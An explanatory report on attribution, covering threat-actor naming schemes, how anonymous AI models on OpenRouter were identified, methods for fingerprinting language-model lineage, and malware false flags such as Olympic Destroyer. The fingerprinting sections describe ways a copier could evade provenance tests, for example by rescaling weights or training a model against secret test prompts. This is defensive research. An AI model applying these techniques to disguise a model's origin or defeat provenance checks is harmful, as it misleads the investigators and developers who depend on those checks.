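On 24 July 2026, Google began replacing numbered names such as APT29 with two-word names. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gives each group a unique first word and a second word for its origin or type: CASTLE for China, RELIC for Russia, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea and COMET for criminals. APT29 became ICE RELIC. Google kept the UNC labels for clusters at an early stage. Names from different companies will still be confusing, since Google's MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE is North Korean and Microsoft's Midnight Blizzard is Russian.

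Other companies already used names that indicated a group's country. CrowdStrike calls Russian groups bears, Chinese groups pandas and Iranian groups kittens (Fortuna, 2023, *threat actor naming conventions a big mess*). Microsoft uses "Blizzard" for Russia and "Typhoon" for China, and Unit 42 uses "Ursa" for Russia. An APT number, by contrast, indicated that Mandiant thought a state was involved, but not which one.

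Google argues that numbers gave defenders too little context, and a country does help them guess what an intruder wants. But it also makes a judgement part of the name. Analysts may have had moderate confidence in Russian sponsorship, but the name "RELIC" doesn't show that. It also doesn't distinguish hackers whom a government directs from those it merely tolerates. If an analyst wrongly adds an incident to a RELIC group, the mistake also attributes that incident to Russia. Even when the country is right, other questions can remain open, as in the Polish case, where two teams agreed on the country but not the agency.

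Companies try to guard against this. Microsoft keeps a temporary label until it has high confidence in an actor's origin or identity. Unit 42 is less cautious in one respect, because it can tag even a new cluster "STA" for state-sponsored, though it also has tags for unknown and mixed motives. A safer design separates the name from the accusation. The MISP Project's open catalogue, *Threat Actor*, has an entry for Unit 61398 of the Chinese army with one field for the suspected sponsor, China, and another for confidence in the attribution, set at 50. Analysts can change either field without renaming the actor.

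### Anonymous models on OpenRouter

AI developers sometimes hide their names temporarily, which provides a small test of these methods. OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to models from many companies, also hosts "stealth" models, whose developers stay anonymous while they collect feedback.

Pony Alpha appeared there on 6 February 2026. It was free, could handle 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), users wondered whether it was DeepSeek's V4, xAI's Grok 4.2 or a version of Anthropic's Claude.

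Two days later, the blogger davedean tested the model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens (*Identifying Pony Alpha*, 2026). Developers tend to keep the same tokenizer for years. The platform reports how many tokens each request uses, so davedean sent 17 short strings and compared the counts with those of four public tokenizers. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched on 16. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 matched on 11, and DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3 on 10 each.

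These totals understate how distinctive the best strings were. Six strings gave the same count with all four tokenizers, so they could not separate the candidates. Only two, a 15-digit number and a control marker that GLM models use, matched GLM-4 alone. The one mismatch was a row of emoji, which davedean took as a sign of a newer GLM model, but another company's modified copy of the tokenizer could also produce a mismatch. davedean did acknowledge in the post that the test identifies a family of tokenizers, not a particular model.

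Other clues supported the same attribution. Some of Pony Alpha's responses identified it as GLM, its style resembled that of earlier GLM models, and Zhipu had announced GLM-5 for around the Lunar New Year, which began a Year of the Horse. On 10 February, Taibo's *Insiders* (2026) reported that informed sources had identified the model as GLM-5. Zhipu confirmed this the next day, five days after Pony Alpha's launch.

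Hunter Alpha followed on 11 March, and this time many developers guessed wrong, taking it for DeepSeek's V4, which the industry had been awaiting for months. A Reuters story in The Standard gives most of their reasons. The model's profile listed a trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, close to what Chinese media expected of V4. Its responses described it as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese, with training data up to May 2025, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* (Jungco, 2026) reports that an engineer, Daniel Dewhurst, also thought its style of reasoning was hard to disguise. On 18 March the phone and car maker Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

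Most of these clues did not distinguish DeepSeek from other Chinese developers. Several companies could have trained a large model in Chinese on data up to May 2025. The specifications matched press reports about V4 but could not be checked against V4 itself, which had not been released. Even style, which seemed to be better evidence, was inconclusive because people take training methods with them when they change companies. Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's team, had worked on DeepSeek's R1 model. No source shows that this caused the resemblance, but it is a plausible explanation. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests, did notice that the architecture did not fully fit DeepSeek's known models.

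The deeper mistake was to start from a list of suspects that left out Xiaomi. With Pony Alpha, users had also guessed the company whose next model they expected, and they were right, but that time davedean could check the guess against a published tokenizer.

In August, after the error had been corrected, the newsletter *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still treated Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek's V4 and used this as a reason to suspect DeepSeek of releasing another anonymous model.

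That model, Ox Alpha, appeared on 20 August and was also Zhipu's. The research firm CTGT matched its token counts to those of recent GLM models on all 11 of its tests, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. The model also returned an unusual error message that GLM models give when Zhipu hosts them. Another analysis of the tokenizer had pointed to an OpenAI design, which led people to suspect Microsoft. One tester, quoted by SiliconANGLE, cautioned that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because a lab can run different models on the same systems. Zhipu ended the argument within a week by claiming the model.

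### A register of unknown developers

An AI security institute, say, could keep a provisional register of such models, giving each a neutral number. It might record the following:

| Field | What to record | What a match could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Token counts for a fixed list of strings | The same developer, or another one building on its open weights |
| Behaviour | Answers to fixed prompts, refusals, whether users can switch off reasoning | Similar training data or methods |
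| Hosting | Error messages, limits on settings, the company running the servers | The same host, perhaps with a different developer |
| Release habits | Platform, price, code name, launch partners, time until someone claims the model | Often just the platform's customs |

As with intrusions, rare traces should count most. The word "Alpha" in a model's name is almost useless as evidence, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast also appeared on OpenRouter under "Alpha" names. A model's output about its own origin deserves little weight too, because its developer can write the answer. Ox Alpha, for example, had instructions not to reveal its origin.

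The register's keepers could require two entries to share rare traces in at least two fields before merging them, and mark weaker links as suspected or possible. Ox Alpha's tokenizer and error message would have justified a suspected link to Zhipu. Hunter Alpha's self-description and style would have justified at most a possible link to DeepSeek, and the keepers could have deleted that link when Xiaomi came forward. Recording the trainer, the modifier and the host in separate fields would prevent anyone from mistaking shared servers for shared authorship.

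The harder problem is that there are few repeat events. An intruder may attack dozens of organisations with the same tools, but a developer might release one anonymous model and never do so again. In *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 described five anonymous launches by Chinese companies between February and August, including a video model from Alibaba and a language model from Ant Group. Only Zhipu appeared twice. Testers can measure a single release better by sending it thousands of prompts, but it still counts as one event.

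The companies also wanted people to learn eventually that the models were theirs. Hunter Alpha stayed anonymous for only a week, while Unit 42 normally watches a cluster for six months before promoting it. A developer with something to hide might never claim its model, and the register would have no entry for a covert project that released nothing.

A test modeled on Mandiant's artificial clusters could partly solve this problem. The register's keepers could remove the names from hundreds of known models and check whether their rules group each company's models together again. This would catch rules that confuse Xiaomi's models with DeepSeek's, but it would probably overstate how well the register works against a developer that deliberately changes its tokenizer, host and habits between releases.

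## Tracing descent through malware code and model fingerprints

Malware authors, like other programmers, reuse code that works. An analyst who finds the same unusual code in two programs can suspect that the same people wrote both, or that one author had the other's files. AI developers reuse each other's work even more heavily, because fine-tuning a base model leaves most of its weights nearly unchanged. Researchers have built tests for this inheritance.

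### Shared code in WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a ransomware worm called WannaCry began spreading to hundreds of thousands of computers, many of them in British hospitals, and locking their files. Three days later Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, pointed out that an early version of WannaCry from February 2017 shared code with Contopee, a 2015 backdoor used by the Lazarus group. Analysts had already tied the group to North Korea and to the intrusion at Sony Pictures.

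To compare programs this way, analysts turn the machine code into readable instructions, split it into functions and remove details that change whenever someone compiles the program, such as memory addresses. They also discard functions from common libraries, since thousands of unrelated programs contain them. The WannaCry passage remained after this filtering. It used a fixed list of 75 encryption settings to open a connection. The security company Symantec noted that the usual library offers more than 300, so two programmers would be very unlikely to pick the same 75 by chance.

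The match did not show that Lazarus had launched the attack, because someone could have copied the passage from the older program. Kaspersky's analysts thought it possible but unlikely that someone had planted the passage as a false clue, partly because it had disappeared from later versions of WannaCry. A week after Mehta's post, Symantec reported stronger evidence. WannaCry had hit a few networks earlier that year, and Symantec had found other Lazarus tools on them, including one that spread the ransomware. These tools were evidence of who had been inside the victims' networks, not just of who had originally written the shared passage.

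WannaCry's most effective component, an attack tool called EternalBlue that the worm used to spread, did not help identify its operators. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it in April 2017. In June the NotPetya malware also used EternalBlue, and Western governments blamed that attack on Russian military intelligence. An analyst who treated EternalBlue as evidence of a common origin would have grouped a North Korean operation with a Russian one. A leak can quickly make a rare tool common, but links that date from before the leak remain useful evidence.

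### Comparing the weights of two models

A model fingerprint is a measurable pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that survives modification and can show descent, even if nobody put it there deliberately. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with different weights even when they share a design and use similar data. Fine-tuning an existing model changes its weights only a little.

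A simple way to compare weights comes from Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism works out which other words matter for the current one, using four grids of weights: the query, key, value and output matrices. The method has three steps:

1. For each layer, calculate the standard deviation of all the weights in the query matrix, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Qwen-2.5 14B, a model from Alibaba, has 48 layers and so yields 48 numbers. Do the same for the other three matrices.
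2. Subtract the average from each list of numbers and divide by the list's own standard deviation, so that curves from different models have the same scale.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves for each matrix type. A result of 1 means that the curves have exactly the same shape, and 0 means no linear relationship. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve by interpolation first.

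The second step makes the curves easier to compare on a graph but doesn't affect the result, since a correlation ignores scale anyway.

Yoon and colleagues checked the method on models with known parents. NVIDIA had fine-tuned one of its Nemotron models from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the two models' curves were almost identical. The curves also stayed similar after Alibaba converted a small Qwen model into a different architecture.

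### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

The paper also alleged that Huawei had made its model Pangu Pro MoE by "upcycling" Qwen-2.5 14B. Upcycling means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts (MoE) and training it further. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many alternative blocks, and only a few of them process any given word. Huawei had released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which has 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025, and a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper on the code-sharing site GitHub four days later.

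The correlations between the two models were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' curves for the feed-forward blocks, which process each word after the attention step, were also very similar. A further clue is that Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as Zhang (2025) reported in the TMTPost article *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*.

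Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, as The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported. The lab also acknowledged using portions of code from other open-source models and said it had marked them as the licences require, according to Zhang's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Yicai, 2025). This is a reasonable explanation of the copyright line, because a company can borrow the code that runs a model and still train its own weights. The line is therefore evidence only of shared code.

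The accusers were hard to identify. The paper lists six names and a shared email address but no institution, and TMTPost reported that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The GitHub page soon disappeared, though an archived copy survived. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July. None of this affects the numbers, which anyone can recalculate because the weights of both models are public.

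A more important objection, raised by commentators on Chinese forums, is that standard deviations alone cannot establish that two models are similar. The objection has merit because the method reduces a matrix with millions of weights to a single number. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so 48 layers supply far fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence. If standard deviations tend to rise with depth in many models, the models' curves will correlate even when the models are unrelated.

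The comparison group was also small. Twelve models make 66 pairs, or 65 without the disputed one. If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3/n. So even if all 65 pairs were unrelated and independent, and none scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, up to 4.6% of unrelated pairs could still score that high by coincidence. The real limit is higher, because the pairs share models and some belong to the same family. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which suggests that a shared training recipe can produce a high score even when neither model was made from the other.

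Other details were shaky. The paper says Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. Pangu's tokenizer also differs from Qwen's, and Yoon and colleagues could explain this only by guessing that Huawei had replaced part of the model. But the match held for all four attention matrices and the feed-forward blocks, and it was well outside the range of most other pairs. The correlation justified closer investigation but was too weak to support a public charge of plagiarism.

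A fair test would apply the method to hundreds of pairs of unrelated models and count how many score above 0.9. Some later papers had reason to run this test but did not. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites the accusation as one reason to develop more reliable tests. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) instead compares its weight-based test with two other methods.

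### Fingerprints that survive rescaling

Another weakness of the standard-deviation method is that a copier can defeat it without retraining anything. Attention depends on the product of the query and key matrices, so doubling the query weights in one layer and halving the key weights there changes the curves but not the model's outputs. Normalising the curves would cancel a rescaling of the whole model, but not one that differs from layer to layer.

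SELF fingerprints the product instead. Suppose that W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, and that a copier disguises them by multiplying W_Q by some invertible matrix C and W_K by the transposed inverse of C. In the product, the disguise cancels out:

(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

SELF takes this product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different perpendicular directions. Shuffling the matrix's rows and columns doesn't change them. SELF also takes the eigenvalues of a second product, W_Qᵀ W_K. It keeps the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, scales every list to the same length and adds up the absolute differences between the two models' values. A total below 24 counts as a match.

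| Model | Compared with | What separates them | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning for conversation | 0.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Llama-2-7B | 500 billion more tokens of training | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Extensive further training on code | 21.0 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B, before retraining | Llama-2-7B | Pruning, which removed most of the weights | 23.3 |
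| Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Unrelated | 34.5 |

Heavy modification therefore brings a descendant close to the threshold. On a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF found 97.9% of related pairs when the threshold allowed 1% false matches. REEF, an earlier method that compares models' internal responses to a set of texts, found 62.7%. SELF's overall accuracy of 99.6% is probably optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold partly for its accuracy on the same benchmark. The main misses involved a merged model, which combined the weights of several others and contained only a small share of its TinyLlama ancestor.

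REEF's false matches depended on which texts the researchers used. Unrelated models scored about 0.2 for similarity to Llama-2-7B with one set of questions, but up to 0.68 with a set of film reviews. An accuser who was free to choose the texts could make a weak case look much stronger.

Other weight-based tests also perform well. *AWM* (Zeng, 2026) reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, although by the 3/n rule, zero false matches in 90 unrelated pairs is still compatible with a false-match rate of about 3%. *Independence Tests for Language Models* derives exact p-values for some cases. A p-value here is the probability of a similarity at least as high as the one observed if the two models had been trained independently. HonestAGI reported its correlation without a p-value that accounted for how similar unrelated models normally are.

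One test uses the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) recorded models' internal states while the models processed harmful and harmless prompts, and used the average difference between the two as the fingerprint. This identified the right base family for all 76 descendants they tested. But after pruning, a Llama model's similarity to its relatives fell to about 0.3, while unrelated models scored less than 0.1. Similarity fell to about 0.5 in two models whose safeguards had been deliberately broken. That was still enough for a match, but two models is a small sample, and investigators of dangerous releases would most want to trace models of this kind.

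### Identifying a model from its answers

Often an investigator can only send prompts to a suspect model and read the answers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, designed a test called LLMPrint for this situation. They pick two words at random, then use an algorithm to write a string of text after which the base model slightly prefers one word to the other. Because the preference is slight, an unrelated model is about equally likely to prefer either word. The algorithm also makes all other words improbable, so that small changes to the model don't obscure the choice.

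The base model's either-or choices on about 300 such prompts form its fingerprint. The investigator gives the suspect model the same prompts and counts how many of its choices match the base model's. If the suspect model's operator doesn't reveal word probabilities, the investigator runs each prompt about 100 times. The suspect model counts as a descendant if it matches the base model much more often than a group of unrelated models does.

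Hu and colleagues tested five base models and about 700 suspect models. Using only the models' answers, LLMPrint detected 87% to 96% of those with further training, depending on the base. It detected 81% to 98% of quantised models, which store their weights with fewer digits to save memory. False matches never exceeded 1.5%. The descendants it missed had usually lost a lot of general ability, so Hu and colleagues attribute the misses to degraded models rather than weak fingerprints. That is only partly reassuring, since someone who wants a model for one dangerous task may not care if it gets worse at everything else. Anyone who knows the prompts can also train the model to reverse its choices, so the prompts have to stay secret.

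LLMPrint did much worse in a later comparison. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested it and three other methods on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. One measure was AUC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one. LLMPrint scored 0.516, where guessing would score 0.5. At a 1% false-match rate, it found only 7% of the related pairs.

Much of the difference came from how the researchers entered the prompts. A newly trained base model continues raw text, while a chat model receives each prompt inside a template that marks the user's turn. The researchers fingerprinted base models using raw text but gave many suspect models the same prompts inside a template, which was enough to change those models' choices. When every model received raw text, a method called Model Provenance Testing scored 0.988. An investigator with access only to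 a public chat service cannot choose the format, so the harder test with mixed formats is more realistic. However, the researchers who ran the comparison had developed a competing method.

The Stemma method uses multiple-choice questions, so differences in wording don't matter. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out which copy descends from which by looking for inherited variants, and Stemma looks for inherited mistakes. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 on which the source model prefers a wrong answer by a wide margin and keeps choosing it when the options are reordered. It also drops questions on which an unrelated model tends to give the same wrong answer. In one example, a chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched the source's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while the smaller, separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the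 counts were 32 and 21.

Stemma's AUC was 0.967 on the 770 pairs, and it found 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-match rate. It did slightly better when the suspects had different system prompts or sampling settings. Its developers did not test it against deliberate evasion. The questions come from a public set, so a copier could train a model to change its answers to them. The developers advise against basing attribution on a score alone.

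### Searching a thousand candidates

These error rates apply to a comparison between two particular models. An investigator with an anonymous model may have to compare it with every known base model and many of their descendants. With a 1% false-match rate and 1,000 unrelated candidates, the expected number of false matches is:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Suppose that one of the 1,000 candidates is the true source and that the test detects 87.8% of true sources, as Stemma did. The search will produce about eleven matches on average, ten of them false. If all the candidates seemed equally likely beforehand, any one match has only about an 8% chance of being correct. A match would be far stronger evidence if independent information, such as a leaked document, had already pointed to that model. Even with 50 candidates, a model with no relative among them has about a 40% chance of at least one false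 match, assuming that the errors are independent.

A test run against 1,000 candidates would need a false-match rate of 1 in 20,000 to keep the expected number of false matches at 0.05. By the 3/n rule, showing that a test is this accurate would take about 60,000 comparisons of unrelated pairs with no false matches, whereas Stemma's benchmark had 672 such pairs.

A second test on the matches would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. An investigator could screen all the candidate models by their answers and then compare weights for the few that match. But if both tests are sensitive to similar training data, they may produce the same errors, and counting their results as separate evidence would repeat the double-counting mistake from intrusion cases.

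Qiu and colleagues try to solve the problem by judging all the candidates together. Their method measures how far the suspect's answers are from each candidate's on up to 100,000 short prompts. It then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, repeatedly shuffling the distances among the candidates to estimate what chance would produce. If the closest candidate stands out, the method adds it to a list of possible ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

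With enough prompts, and under certain statistical assumptions, the list should include every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. In tests drawn from 455 models, with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. Methods that judged each candidate separately produced more false matches as the pool grew. Qiu and colleagues report that, with 50 candidates, REEF wrongly flagged most models that had no ancestor in the pool.

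The guarantee limits the risk of leaving out a true ancestor, but not the risk of including an unrelated model. It also doesn't cover ancestors missing from the pool, which no statistical method could list. The shuffling treats all unrelated candidates as equally distant from the suspect, but models from the same family can be closer than others. Qiu and colleagues found that such models caused more errors in larger pools. The tests covered only models with up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the most capable ones.

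### Adding unknown families to a register

*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses image and speech generators whose ancestor is missing. Its system, LineagePrint, needs only a set of files from the same generator. An existing neural network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, converts each image into a list of numbers. LineagePrint keeps the combinations of numbers that best separate known generators and averages them over the set. It then measures the distance from this average to the nearest fingerprint in a register. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it flags the set as coming from an unknown generator.

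The researchers tested LineagePrint on sets of eight images from 29 unknown models, with 12 generators in the register. Its AUC for telling unknown from registered generators was 0.89, compared with 0.63 for single images. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it flagged 66% of the sets from unknown models and wrongly flagged 2% of those from registered generators. On speech, with 16 recordings per set, the AUC was 0.83.

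LineagePrint adds unknown generators to its register by grouping flagged sets with similar fingerprints and giving each group a new, unnamed entry. Mandiant similarly opens a numbered cluster for an unidentified intruder. In a test with 19 unregistered generators, LineagePrint assigned 76% of later sets to the right new entry and the rest to the wrong one, so investigators would have to treat the entries as provisional and expect to split some of them.

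How well these fingerprints survive modification depends on the kind of change. Lightly modified descendants of the Stable Diffusion image models matched the right base model in 551 of 576 sets. Models heavily fine-tuned toward a distinct style, such as anime, matched it in 1 of 360. Swapping a single component, the decoder that turns a model's internal result into an image, made all 24 sets from one version of Stable Diffusion match another version instead.

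Websites compress and resize images, so the investigator needs to process the reference images from known generators in the same way. With unprocessed reference images, false alarms rose from 2% to 35%.

### What descent proves

A strong match between weights can identify a base model with high confidence, because independent training would not produce the same weights. Looser measures of similarity need more care. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* examined which models in a catalogue of 1,159 most resembled NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue, but 28.1% of the closest neighbours of Nemotron models built on Qwen weights and 20.4% of the closest neighbours of those NVIDIA had trained itself. Training on text generated by Qwen models could produce the second resemblance, but these figures cannot show that it did. Cisco describes its results as consistent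 with the documented lineage, not as an independent reconstruction of how the models were trained.

The base model is also only part of a model's history. DeepSeek made several small models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1. SELF correctly matches them to Qwen and Llama, but its result shows no sign of DeepSeek's role. Accusations of distillation therefore need other evidence.

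SELF also barely distinguished among the three parents of EvoLLM-JP, a merged model. EvoLLM-JP's distances from them were nearly identical (2.11, 2.15 and 2.19) because all three descend from the same Mistral model.

A match doesn't identify who modified or released the descendant either. If an anonymous upload matched Qwen, investigators would learn that Alibaba trained the base model, but anyone can download Qwen's weights, so the match would hardly narrow down who modified the model or uploaded the result. A match to a model that its developer had never released would narrow the suspects considerably, to people with access to the weights and anyone who might have stolen them. Likewise, the use of EternalBlue pointed to far fewer suspects before the exploit leaked publicly in April 2017 than afterward.

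A failure to find a match is harder to interpret. The suspect model may descend from a known model that someone has pruned or retrained too heavily for the test, or from a model that nobody has registered. It may also have no ancestor. The image generator Playground v2 has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion XL, but its developers trained it from scratch, and its fingerprint is as far from Stable Diffusion XL's as from those of older Stable Diffusion versions. If an unknown developer has trained a language model from scratch, investigators could record its fingerprint and wait for a related model to appear. But if the developer trains its next model from scratch too, a weight-based test will not connect the two.

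## False flags and planted provenance

Analysts using code comparison or model fingerprints treat an unlikely resemblance as a sign of common origin. An attacker who knows this can fake the resemblance, as the people behind an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics did.

### The attack on the Pyeongchang Games

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, malware began wiping computers that supported the Games. Display monitors, wi-fi and the Olympics website went down, according to press reports summarised in Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. Many visitors could not print their tickets, which left empty seats. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, collected passwords on each computer and used them to spread to the next. It then deleted files and tampered with the disk encryption so the machine would not restart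 properly.

Researchers soon suspected three countries. Intezer, a company that specialises in recognising reused code, found fragments "uniquely linked" to the Chinese groups APT3, APT10 and APT12, according to SecurityWeek. Some of this evidence was weak. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team, noted that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with an APT3 tool for stealing passwords, but that the tool was derived from Mimikatz, a program anyone can download. A function for generating encryption keys was harder to dismiss, because Intezer had seen it only in APT10's malware.

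Other clues suggested North Korea. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* reported "trivial but consistent" similarities to malware from the Lazarus group. Talos found that Olympic Destroyer overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as did a wiper from Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. But descriptions of that wiper were public, so anyone could have imitated it.

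Olympic Destroyer also resembled NotPetya, the malware Western governments had blamed on Russian military intelligence. Both spread through the same legitimate Windows administration tools. Later in February, anonymous US intelligence officials said Russian military spies had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’*.

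Recorded Future blamed nobody. It warned that analysts who accept weak enough similarities can tell a coherent story about any of the three countries.

### How Kaspersky exposed the forgery

Most programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain a hidden record called the Rich header, which lists the tools that produced the program and how many pieces each contributed. Olympic Destroyer's wiper had exactly the same Rich header as an earlier Bluenoroff program, which suggested that the same people had built both.

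Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February, but its analysts thought it "too good to be true" and did not publicly blame Lazarus. They checked whether the header described the program that contained it. The header listed an old toolkit, Visual Studio 6, and three C++ source files. However, the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The analysts then built an almost identical program with Visual Studio 2010. Its header was completely different, with 14 C++ items instead of three.

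Investigators concluded that someone had copied the header from Bluenoroff's program into the wiper. This meant changing only a few bytes, but the rest of the wiper didn't match the header because the attackers had not rebuilt the program with the old tools.

The attackers also seem to have forgotten the disguise once. On the day of the attack, someone in France uploaded another version of the wiper to a malware-scanning service. This version had a genuine header and lacked the usual 60-minute delay before shutdown, so Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had built it in a hurry. Its recorded build time was 10:42. An attacker can alter a build time, but US prosecutors later said that the wiping at the Games' IT supplier began at about 7:42 pm Korean time, or 10:42 GMT. This match supports the recorded time, unless the prosecutors got theirs from the same file.

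The forged header showed that someone wanted to implicate Lazarus, but not who. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left that question open, but noted that the attackers' VPN service and hosting company had appeared in earlier operations by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. This was weak evidence, because the same hosting company, MonoVM, also appears in the notes to *Attributing digital covert action* (2024) in connection with a website that the FBI linked to Iran.

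In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that they spent the months before the Olympic Destroyer attack studying Lazarus malware so they could mimic it. Two of them, Andrienko and Pliskin, allegedly wrote parts of Olympic Destroyer. Preparations for the attack began on 4 December 2017, the day before the International Olympic Committee barred Russians from competing under their own flag because of state-sponsored doping.

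The indictment also describes activity that could not have been discovered from the malware alone. For example, it alleges that shortly after the attack the officers logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news about its effects. It does not explain how prosecutors know this, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) stresses that the charges are only accusations. When the charges became public, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) stated with high confidence that the probability that the unit was responsible was 95% or more, and said that the GRU had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. The indictment names only Lazarus as a group the officers imitated, and the overlap through Mimikatz could have arisen without deception. Some of the misleading Chinese clues may therefore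 have been accidental.

### Invented personas and other people's tools

A false flag can be much simpler than a forged header. On 8 April 2015, a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate, which claimed to support Islamic State, took the French television network TV5Monde off the air and posted messages on its Facebook page. The disguise was little more than a name and some slogans, but it initially misled the French authorities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*. By June, French police had blamed a Russian group and called the CyberCaliphate a false flag, according to Sophos' *IRON TWILIGHT Supports Active Measures*. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* later listed "CyberCaliphate" among the GRU's aliases, and the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) formally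 attributed the sabotage to the GRU.

A persona can also mix real material with forgeries. In May 2015 a "Yemen Cyber Army" claimed to have hacked the Saudi foreign ministry, and WikiLeaks published a collection of Saudi diplomatic cables the next month. Iranian media then reported that a cable revealed a Saudi bribe to a UN human rights investigator. WikiLeaks asked which cable they meant, and *The Guardian* found that the forgers had combined two real Saudi letterheads into a fake one. *Attributing digital covert action* treats the hacking, the leak and the influence campaign as separate components. It attributes at least one of them to Iranian intelligence, although the affair as a whole had remained unattributed.

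The Russian-linked group Turla did something harder to detect by using another group's genuine tools. The NSA (2019), in a joint advisory with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that two spying tools Turla used, Neuron and Nautilus, were very likely Iranian, and that the Iranians behind them almost certainly did not know Turla was using them. Turla had broken into an Iranian group's systems and taken files, passwords and lists of victims. It also searched more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor, and used some of the backdoors it found to enter networks that interested it.

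Kaspersky's consistency check would have found nothing wrong with these tools, because they were genuine. The evidence was in how people used them. On some victims' computers, the software had been installed from an address linked to Iranian hackers and later accessed from a Turla address. The scanning was also evidence, because whoever had installed the backdoors would not have needed to search for them. The advisory says Turla was pursuing its own intelligence requirements. It doesn't say Turla wanted to frame Iran, and extra victims are reason enough to steal another group's access. Even so, an investigator who had found only the Iranian software could have blamed Iran.

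### Weighing a trace by what it costs to fake

A trace deserves more weight if faking it would have required scarce access, a lot of work or the cooperation of many people. Rarity alone offers no such protection. Suppose that two unrelated programs would share a Rich header by chance only once in a million times. A match might seem to multiply the odds on Lazarus by a million. But if a culprit other than Lazarus would copy the header one time in 20, the match can multiply them by no more than:

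1 ÷ (1/20) = 20

Once analysts know that the header is forged, it is evidence that Lazarus is innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that other culprits would plant a faulty copy of Lazarus's header one time in 20, and Lazarus itself would do so one time in 1,000. Discovering the forgery would then divide the odds that Lazarus was responsible by 50. A double bluff by Lazarus would still be possible, but it would not be the best guess.

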